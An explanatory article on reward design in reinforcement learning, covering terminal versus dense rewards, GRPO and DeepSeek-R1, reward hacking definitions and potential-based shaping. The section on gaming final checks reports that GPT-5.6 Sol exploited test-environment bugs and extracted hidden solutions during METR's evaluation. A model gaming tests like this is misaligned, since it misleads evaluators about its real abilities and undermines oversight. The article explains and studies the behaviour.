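# Learned Dense Rewards and Terminal Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

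## Rewards, episodes and the choices behind a reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and whoever sets up the training has to decide when the agent receives it and what produces it. It can arrive once, at the end of an attempt, or at many points along the way. It can come from a fixed check, such as an answer key, or from a second trained model. These choices arise in every use of reinforcement learning, from balancing a pole on a cart to training language models on mathematics problems.

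### The training loop

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and most other textbooks call the sequence of states and actions in an episode a trajectory.

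Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 for every step on which the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the agent learns that it gets more reward by heating the room when it is cold and leaving the heater off when it is warm.

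What the agent maximises is the expected return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards usually counting for less. From step t onwards the return is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps ahead is worth 0.84, so finishing early pays slightly better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which works through these figures, also offers a second reading of the discount: it amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will stop at the next step. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

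Language models fit the same loop, with some parts simplified. The starting state is a prompt, and the action is the model's whole answer or, on a finer view, each token (a word or piece of a word). The prompt and answer make up a complete episode. According to Lambert, the entire answer usually receives one score and γ equals 1, so a reward at the last token counts in full for the first.

### A ten-step corridor

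A toy problem makes many of the arguments about rewards easy to check by hand. An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and moves one cell left or right at each step. A step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0. The episode also ends at a step limit, which is ten unless stated otherwise, so the agent must move right at every step to succeed. An untrained policy that moves left or right with equal probability succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes.

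The standard way to learn from such outcomes, at least for language models, is a policy-gradient method. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and then, for every action in them, changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. The factor A is the advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. The update makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In the simplest version, A is the return minus a baseline, such as the average return of the batch. If the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

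Suppose each cell in the corridor has its own adjustable score, which a logistic function turns into the probability of stepping right, and γ is 1. If one episode in 1,024 succeeds, the baseline is about 0.001 and the successful episode has an advantage of 0.999. A single update on that episode, with a learning rate of 1, raises the probability of stepping right from 0.50 to 0.62 in all ten cells. The chance of crossing the corridor rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 114.

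The policy therefore learns a good deal from one success, once it happens, but much less from failures. In an episode with nine steps to the right and one to the left, every action gets an advantage of −0.001, including the nine useful steps. In a batch without any success, every return equals the baseline, so the policy does not change. Working out which actions in an episode caused its result is the problem of credit assignment. When the only reward comes at the end, solving it depends almost entirely on averaging over many episodes.

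Some algorithms ease the problem with a value function, a second network that predicts the remaining return from each state and serves as the baseline. Different tokens in one answer can then have different advantages even though the only reward comes at the end. Algorithms without a value function typically give every token in an answer the same advantage. One example is group-relative training (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. A value function differs from a dense reward because it only estimates the return under the reward the designer has already chosen, and its targets change as the policy changes.

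### Three separate choices

The contrast between a "terminal" reward and a "learned" one runs together three decisions that a designer can make separately.

One choice is when the reward comes. A terminal reward comes once, at the end of an episode, and is the usual form of a sparse reward, while a dense reward comes at many or all steps. Another choice is the source of the reward. A verifier is a program or procedure that checks the final result, such as a unit test for code or an answer key for arithmetic. A reward model is a trained model whose output serves as the reward. Usage varies, and the "verifiers" in the paper that introduced GSM8K (a set of grade-school mathematics problems), which Lambert quotes, are trained networks and therefore reward models as defined here. The remaining choice is whether the source stays fixed while the policy trains or changes along with it.

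The most common reward model learns from human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

matches the choices people made, where σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 means even odds and a gap of 1 means about 73%. Only the gaps carry meaning, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions as they were. Such a model usually reads a whole answer and returns one number after the last token. The reward is therefore learned, and it is also terminal.

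The opposite combination, a dense reward with no trained model behind it, is just as ordinary. In CartPole, a textbook task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the agent earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track. A hand-written distance bonus in the corridor, say 0.1 for every step right, is of the same kind.

| Example | When the reward comes | Source | Changes during training? |
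|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching cell 10; a unit test on a finished program | At the end | Fixed check | No |
| Preference model scoring a whole answer | At the end | Trained model | No |
| Distance bonus in the corridor; CartPole | Every step | Fixed check | No |
| Process reward model | Every reasoning step | Trained model | No |
| Reward predictor that keeps training on new comparisons | Every step | Trained model | Yes |
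| Discriminator that reads only finished answers | At the end | Trained model | Yes |

A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, commonly with −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one. Lambert cautions that these labels record whether a step is correct, which is not always the same as whether the solution is on the right path.

The retrained reward predictor in the table comes from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Lambert recounts. People compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the predictor kept learning from these comparisons while the agent maximised the predicted reward. A discriminator also changes during training, but it needs no human comparisons. It is a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from reference behaviour, such as expert demonstrations, and its output serves as the reward.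 Adversarial reward learning alternates between training the classifier and training the policy, and it rewards the policy for behaviour that the classifier labels as reference behaviour. A discriminator can score single steps as well as finished answers, so its place in the table's last row is only one option.

An outcome reward model is one borderline case between dense and terminal rewards. It is trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet it outputs a probability of eventual success at every token. A designer can average these probabilities into a single terminal reward, or use the probability at each token as a dense reward.

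Separating these choices makes the evidence easier to interpret. If a process reward model speeds up training, the cause may be the density of its rewards, in which case a hand-written dense reward might have worked as well. If a policy learns the wrong behavior from a preference model, the timing of the reward is probably not the cause.

### Proxy rewards, reward hacking and KL divergence

The training algorithm nearly always receives a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the true reward. The true reward measures what the designers wanted. A preference model's score is a proxy for how useful people find an answer, and a unit test result is a proxy, usually a closer one, for whether a program is correct.

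Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. It can happen without a learned reward, as in the corridor with the distance bonus when γ stays at 1 and the step limit is raised to 100. An agent that walks straight to the end collects ten bonuses of 0.1 and the final 1, for a total of 2. If it instead shuttles between cells 0 and 1 until the step limit, it collects fifty bonuses, for a total of 5, without reaching the end.

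Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but their true values are 1 and 2. Unhackability is a demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues show that once the set of policies includes all those that choose at random among actions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another.

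By that standard almost any useful proxy is hackable in principle, so calling a proxy hackable does little to predict whether a given training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, a reference behaviour used for comparison. The shuttling agent meets this definition even when the base policy is a random walker, which reaches cell 10 within 100 steps more than half the time. The definition excludes milder cases of over-optimisation, in which a policy improves on the base policy and then loses part of that gain in true reward while its proxy reward keeps rising.

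Since a proxy tends to be most reliable near the behaviour its designers had in view, many training recipes limit how far the policy may move. The usual measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the trained policy P and its starting point Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is found by taking outputs x drawn from the trained policy, dividing each one's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. In the corridor with its ten-step limit, a policy that has learned always to go right differs from the coin-flipping policy by log 2, or 0.69, at each step. Over ten steps that comes to 6.9, the logarithm of 1,024. The measure is not symmetric, although people often call it a "distance". Swapping the two policies makes the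 divergence infinite, because the coin-flipping policy takes steps left, to which the trained policy gives zero probability.

The standard objective for training on human preferences maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, β × D(P ‖ Q), for moving away from the starting policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its start. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning with verifiers drop this penalty. Some implementations that keep it subtract it at each token, so a run with a terminal reward can also have a dense term, though that term contains no information about the task.

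### Four views

Researchers who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to build. Some favour rewarding only the final result, preferably through a verifier. Others add intermediate rewards, using a form of reward shaping (extra reward on top of the task's own) that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Others train a dense reward model in advance and then optimise against it, or keep training a discriminator alongside the policy. They disagree about how much a terminal reward slows learning, when a learned reward is misleading, and how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before that reward fails. They also disagree about whether alternating updates converge, what collapses during training, and whether anyone can tie a learned signal to a checked result.

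## The case for rewarding only the final result

The simplest option is to reward the agent only for a correct final result. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for reaching cell 10 describes the whole task, and an agent that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 earns nothing, whereas it earned 5 with the distance bonus. The designer doesn't have to decide which steps count as progress or pay people to label them, and the agent is free to find a route the designer never thought of.

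That freedom matters most where the designer's own ideas about good steps are unreliable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training a reasoning model, explains that the company rewarded only correct answers partly because human-defined patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores. In robotics, *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar principle, taken from Sutton and Barto's textbook, that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve but not how.

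### How GRPO uses a single check

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in earlier work on mathematics and then used it to train R1. With a verifier, one update works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. The verifier checks each final answer and returns 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. DeepSeek's version then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
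4. The policy-gradient update then uses that same advantage for every token in the answer.

Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

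GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline, so it needs no value network. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to unusual results. If a fraction q of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each wrong one has −√(q/(1 − q)). In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1, a lone correct answer gets 3.87 and the fifteen wrong ones get −0.26 each, while a lone wrong answer gets −3.87.

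*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes that the advantage is constant across an answer, so the update cannot separate good tokens from bad ones. If an answer contains a mistake, corrects it and ends correctly, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. The policy can learn to avoid the mistake only from other answers, in which the same mistake more often leads to failure.

GRPO limits how far the policy moves with a clipping rule and a KL penalty. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy differed slightly from the one that had written the answers. Clipping removes any incentive to raise the probability of a correct answer beyond 1 + ε times its old value. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, a loose limit that allows an elevenfold rise. The KL penalty, which discourages the policy from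 moving away from a reference policy, had a coefficient of only 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point.

The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) does use a value network. DeepSeek objects that this network is usually about as large as the policy, and that predicting the final reward from a partial answer gets harder as answers get longer, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. PPO's parameter λ controls how much the advantages depend on the value network's predictions for later tokens. At λ = 1, PPO uses the actual final result and keeps the network only as a baseline. On MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, a common setting, but nearly as well when λ was 1. This comparison used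 one fairly small model, but it fits the view that the final result is a better guide than a learned estimate of progress towards it.

GRPO requires neither a verifier nor a terminal reward. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version in which a reward model scores intermediate steps, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. So a good result with GRPO is not by itself evidence for terminal rewards.

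### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

The best-known test of the terminal view is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO from a pretrained base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Training used two equally weighted rewards, both fixed checks on the finished response. The first was for correctness, which the verifier checked by comparing the final answer with a reference answer in mathematics and by running test cases in programming. The second was for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

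Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek never rewarded these behaviors directly.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was often hard to read. Leaving the method open is a drawback when the designer cares how the model reaches its answer. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on readable examples and then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward made the output easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

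DeepSeek considered process reward models as well, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using them:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labelling may not be good enough, and manual labelling does not scale.
- A trained process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

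Only dense rewards require defining and judging individual steps, which is difficult. This could be a serious problem for a model like R1-Zero, which can abandon an approach halfway and start again, because the abandoned steps were wrong but perhaps useful. Reward hacking can also affect terminal rewards, because those can come from a trained model too. DeepSeek used neither trained process reward models nor trained outcome reward models for its reasoning tasks because of this risk, so its objection applies to learned rewards whether they are dense or terminal.

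"Inevitably" may be too strong, since DeepSeek did use trained preference models for general tasks such as writing. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This suggests that a learned reward can be useful if training on it is brief.

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, says process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale training are too small to justify the extra computation. Both versions add that DeepSeek's failures with these models do not imply that the approach cannot work. Neither compares figures for a process reward model with R1-Zero's, so the results show that a terminal reward can be enough to train a strong reasoning model, but not that it works better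 than a good dense reward.

Rewarding only the final answer was still a standard research set-up in 2026. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), sets the GRPO reward to 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. But a research paper is weak evidence about how leading developers train their own models, and DeepSeek's reasons are one company's account from 2025.

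### Robots that lose a point at every step

Vasan and colleagues make the comparison missing from DeepSeek's work, though with hand-written dense rewards rather than learned ones. Their agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. They class this as an extreme form of sparse reward. It is literally dense, but its value never changes, so the agent gets information only from the episode's total.

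They first tested it in simulation on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. They compared three set-ups:

- **Guiding reward:** minus the distance to the target at each step, or 1 when the fingertip is inside it. Episodes last 1,000 steps.
- **Contact reward:** 1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere, again for 1,000 steps.
- **Minimum time:** −1 per step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops.

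Each set-up had 30 training runs with the same algorithm and settings, on an easy and a hard version of the task. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, whose learning curves also varied more. This order was reversed for the final policies, with minimum-time policies reaching the target about three times as fast on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one, and staying inside it for longer.

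On the hard version, they even scored higher on the guiding reward than the policies trained to maximise it. Training on the guiding reward had therefore failed to find its best policy, so that policy cannot have been the whole problem. The dense reward sped up early learning but left the agent with a mediocre solution.

It's less clear how much of this the constant reward explains. The minimum-time set-up also ended episodes at the goal and required the arm to slow down there, and agents trained in the other two set-ups had trouble stopping. Some of the difference may come from those rules. A cleaner test would have used the same rules in all three set-ups.

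The team then trained four real robots from scratch using camera images. In the table, "initial hits" are the times the untrained policy reached the goal during 20,000 steps of random movement.

| Robot and task | Initial hits | Training steps | Robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: move a camera close to a bean bag | 7.8 to 13.0, depending on the time limit | 60,000 | 1.1 hours |
| UR5 arm: move the fingertip to a red target on a screen | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 hours |
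| Create, a mobile robot: reach a green sticky note | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 hours |
| Vector, a small mobile robot: approach its charger | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 hours |

These hours leave out resets and battery charging. The Franka figure also looks too high, since 60,000 steps at the stated 25 per second take about 0.7 hours. The paper's summary puts training at two to three hours, which is a reasonable rough figure but too low for Vector.

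The two arms were the only robots on which Vasan and colleagues compared the final minimum-time policies with policies trained on a guiding reward. The minimum-time policies were marginally faster and stayed on target longer. The simulations had also favoured them, but with a much larger gain in speed. Still, a designer who can recognise success in a camera image may not need to engineer anything more.

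### Why the constant reward gives no early guidance

The corridor example shows the weakness of this reward. With a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 100 steps, every failed attempt totals −100, whether the agent got as far as cell 9 or never left cell 0. A batch without a success therefore gives the policy nothing to learn from, just as with a single reward at the end. If one episode reaches cell 10 in 40 steps, its return of −40 is higher than the rest. The agent can then also learn that 20 steps are better than 40, which it could not learn from a final reward of 1 with γ = 1.

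A value function does not remove the difficulty. Vasan and colleagues used an algorithm that has one, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent never reaches the goal, the discounted sum of its −1 rewards is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 from any state, ignoring reset penalties and the algorithm's bonus for random behaviour. The correct prediction is then the same everywhere, so it gives no information about where the goal is.

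Learning therefore depends on how often the untrained policy succeeds by accident. In the simulations, learning tended to be better when there were more of these accidental hits, and the team adopted a rule of thumb of at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. Checking this takes at most about 35 minutes at the usual speeds of robot control. If there are too few hits, the designer can change the time limit after which the robot resets. On the Franka arm, a 30-second limit gave 7.8 hits, compared with 12.6 for 3 seconds and 13.0 for 6 seconds, perhaps because resetting an arm stuck in an unhelpful position helps more than giving it extra time.

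The successful robot runs were thus on tasks that random movement could already solve occasionally. R1-Zero had a similar advantage, since its base model solved 15.6% of the competition's problems before any reinforcement learning. We can learn little from either result about tasks on which the starting policy essentially never succeeds.

### When the final check can be gamed

Agents can game final checks too. For example, a program can pass a unit test without doing what the designer wanted.

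A recent example is a 26 June post by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. It found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though this finding is unfavorable to the company.

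When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. With the cheating runs counted as failures, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these values reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

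METR's finding concerns evaluation. It shows that a capable model can pass a final check without doing the task, but not that terminal rewards taught it to do so. Testing that requires training experiments, such as Countdown-Code. But if a verifier accepts a cheating answer during training, GRPO treats the answer as correct and reinforces every token in it, including those that carried out the cheat.

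A check of the final answer can also give a lucky guess the same reward as a sound argument. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, on which a blind guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

I think the objection narrows the case for terminal rewards but doesn't defeat it. A learned reward can also be gamed, and a fixed check has the advantage that people can inspect it and fix the loopholes they find. Inspecting and fixing checks takes work. For example, when DeepSeek prepared programming problems for R1's initial fine-tuning, it generated candidate test cases, used known correct programs to remove invalid ones, and then selected those that exposed known incorrect programs.

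For some tasks, no amount of work produces a dependable way to check the final result. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning data because their correctness was too hard to determine, and it had difficulty building reliable rewards for writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

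## The case for hints that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent rewarded only by a final check has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. A designer who understands the task can usually fill that gap with extra rewards, or hints, along the way, but the agent may find a way to collect them without finishing. One response is to allow only hints that provably leave the best policy unchanged, which a simple rule can produce.

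### Riding in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away, using one neural network for balancing and another for steering. An untrained agent will almost never reach the target by chance, so a reward for arriving helps little at first. They tried a shaping reward that seemed reasonable, but the agent rode in a loop and collected it repeatedly, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the task. Some twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to reach the target without shaping.

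The same thing can happen in the corridor. Let reaching cell 10 pay 10 and every step to the right pay 1, with nothing deducted for a step to the left. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and there is no step limit. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56

in bonuses and 10 × 0.99⁹ = 9.14 for the goal, about 18.7 in total. An agent that steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1 for ever gets a bonus on every other step:

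1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) = 50.3

It overtakes the direct agent after 47 steps. A larger reward for reaching the goal would solve the problem here, but it would have to be about 49 for finishing to become the best choice, or about 499 with γ at 0.999. The designer would need to know the whole task well to choose a safe number.

### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. Their rule starts by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For every move from s to s′, the agent then receives

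F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Roughly, the agent is paid for reaching a better state and charged for leaving it.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps only the two ends remain:

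total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the hints add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so the hints change every policy's return from a given start by the same constant. The best policy and the ranking of the others therefore stay the same. The same argument works from any later state s, where the constant is −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes next.

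In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, which is −10 in cell 0, −1 in cell 9 and 0 at the goal. A step right from cell 0 gives a reward of 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and the step back from cell 1 gives 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. The table compares three policies, all starting in cell 0.

| Policy | Goal reward only | With 1 per step right | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
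| Walk straight to the goal | 9.14 | 18.70 | 19.14 |
| Step right, step back, then walk straight | 8.95 | 19.32 | 18.95 |
| Step back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 10 |

Every figure in the last column is 10 higher than the corresponding figure for the goal reward alone. With the careless bonus, a route with even one detour scores higher than the direct route.

### What the guarantee requires

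An episode that never ends has no final state, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) has to shrink to zero on its own as T grows. It does if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the potential grew by 2% per step forever, a discount of 1% per step would not be enough to shrink the term.

In episodes that end, the final potential must be zero, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer gives every cell in the corridor, including the goal, a potential of −20. This constant potential adds a reward of 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 at every step. An agent that wanders forever collects a discounted total of 20, while one that walks straight to the goal gets only 11.0. Setting the goal's potential to zero makes the shaping reward on the last step 20 and raises the direct route's total to 29.1, above the 20 from wandering. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of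 Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the potential must also be zero where a training episode is cut off at a step limit.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the potential form is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the task. Any other change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, may then produce a worse policy. But a bonus without this form can still be harmless. In the corridor with a prize of 10, a bonus of 0.1 for each step right doesn't have the potential form, yet a designer who knows the corridor can check that walking straight to the goal is still the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

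### Why a loop can still pay

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from this kind of shaping. That may seem to conflict with the corridor, where stepping right from cell 0 and back again pays

1.09 + 0.99 × (−0.90) = 0.199

Discounting causes this. A loop of n steps that returns to state s yields a total shaping reward of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. But the agent would have received 10 from the shaping without the loop. Here the loop yields 0.199 and returns the agent to cell 0, from which it would receive another 10, now discounted by 0.99² to 9.801. These add up to the same 10, part of which the agent receives early. The loop also delays reaching the goal by two steps.

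Rewards for single steps can mislead in a similar way. In a longer corridor, an agent 150 cells from the goal would receive 0.99 × (−151) + 150 = 0.51 for a step in the wrong direction and 2.49 for a step in the right direction. The sums over whole episodes still cancel, but an algorithm that has just started learning has not yet estimated those sums and may repeat whichever action was rewarded first.

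### An unchanged optimum does not mean faster learning

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly an algorithm will find it. For some algorithms, the hints make no difference. GRPO, for example, compares the total rewards of several answers to one prompt. The answers all start from the same state, so a potential adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The potential does affect a policy-gradient method that credits each action with the rewards that follow it, but only as a baseline, because the return from state s changes by −Φ(s) for every action.

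Potentials have more effect on algorithms that learn from their own predictions. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. In the corridor with all estimates at zero and only the goal reward, every update is zero until the agent first reaches cell 10. With the potential, the estimate for a first step right rises at once and the estimate for a step back falls, so the agent can start heading for a goal it has never seen.

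Wiewiora proved that adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates has exactly the same effect as giving the shaping rewards. In the corridor, the learner with shaping rewards starts with estimates of 0 and receives 1.09 for its first step right, so the bracket in its update is 1.09. The learner with adjusted estimates starts at −10 in cell 0 and −9 in cell 1 and receives no reward for that step, so its bracket is 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. By induction, the two learners make the same updates for as long as they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if these depend only on the differences between estimates in a state, as in most common exploration methods.

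A potential therefore helps or hurts learning just as an initial value estimate does. Wiewiora points out that when an agent must find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates keep that time polynomial. A potential that is highest at the wrong end of the corridor would leave the best policy unchanged but could greatly delay finding it.

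Müller and Kudenko show that even an ideal hint can fail if the learner's starting estimates are wrong. The ideal potential is V*(s), the highest expected return available from state s. In the corridor, it is 9.14 in cell 0 and 10 in cell 9. With this potential, every step right has a total reward of exactly 0, while a step left or into the wall loses between 0.09 and 0.20, so a single step can tell good actions from bad. But on a 25-by-25 grid, a Q-learner whose estimates all started at 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps, because it had to try every action before the estimates came down. It also did not converge in that time when they started at −1, because the first action it tried soon looked better than the untried ones, even if it was wrong. It converged quickly when they started at 0.

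Their condition for the first update is that a useful step should give a reward greater than (1 − γ) times the initial estimate, and a useless step should not. The corridor's distance potential fails this condition. Walking into the wall at cell 0 gives a reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, which is above zero, so a learner that tries the wall first may keep bumping into it. Adding 10 to the potential of every cell except the goal fixes this by making the reward for staying in cell 0 zero, and it doesn't change the order of those cells.

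In deep reinforcement learning the initial estimates come from a neural network and are hard to set, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential, which raises each non-terminal reward by b, and choose b to offset both the initial estimate and the task's constant reward per step. They tested this in four settings:

- **Grid with a reward only at the goal:** for each of three starting estimates, only the predicted shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.
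- **Grid with −1 per step:** the predicted shift again did best, but some of its five runs failed completely. With γ at 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, b is 1 and the potential falls by 20, so ending an episode pays about 20 extra. The experiment paid this at the time limit too, and some agents learned to return to the cell where an earlier episode had run out of time.
- **CartPole:** the task pays 1 per step, so the theory favours a negative shift, and the potential is highest when the pole is upright. With shifts of 0 or below, agents reached a better policy sooner than without shaping. With positive shifts, their scores stayed close to zero.
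- **Mountain Car:** a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, at −1 per step, and the potential is its speed. Only shifts of 0 and 1 led to reliable success, and 1, the predicted value, did best.

Shifting also has limits, because a small improvement can receive a negative reward when potentials are positive. If the potential is the cell number, a step forward from cell 150 of a corridor gives a reward of 0.99 × 151 − 150 = −0.51. No smooth potential avoids this for every step size, though Müller and Kudenko found that potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal can give positive rewards for smaller steps.

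### Hints that change over time or depend on the action

A potential over states can only describe which states are good, but advice is often about actions, such as "turn left here", so researchers have extended the rule. One extension assigns a potential to each state-action pair and adds the reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). This shifts the values of different actions in the same state by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action. Another extension lets the potential change during training. The added terms still cancel if the potential credited on arriving in a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it, but Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial value estimates no longer holds.

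In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues combined these two ideas to turn any advice into a potential, Φ, learned alongside the policy. They claimed that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later showed that this was wrong. The correction has to use the current Φ, because the initial value is right only for the first state and action the agent visits.

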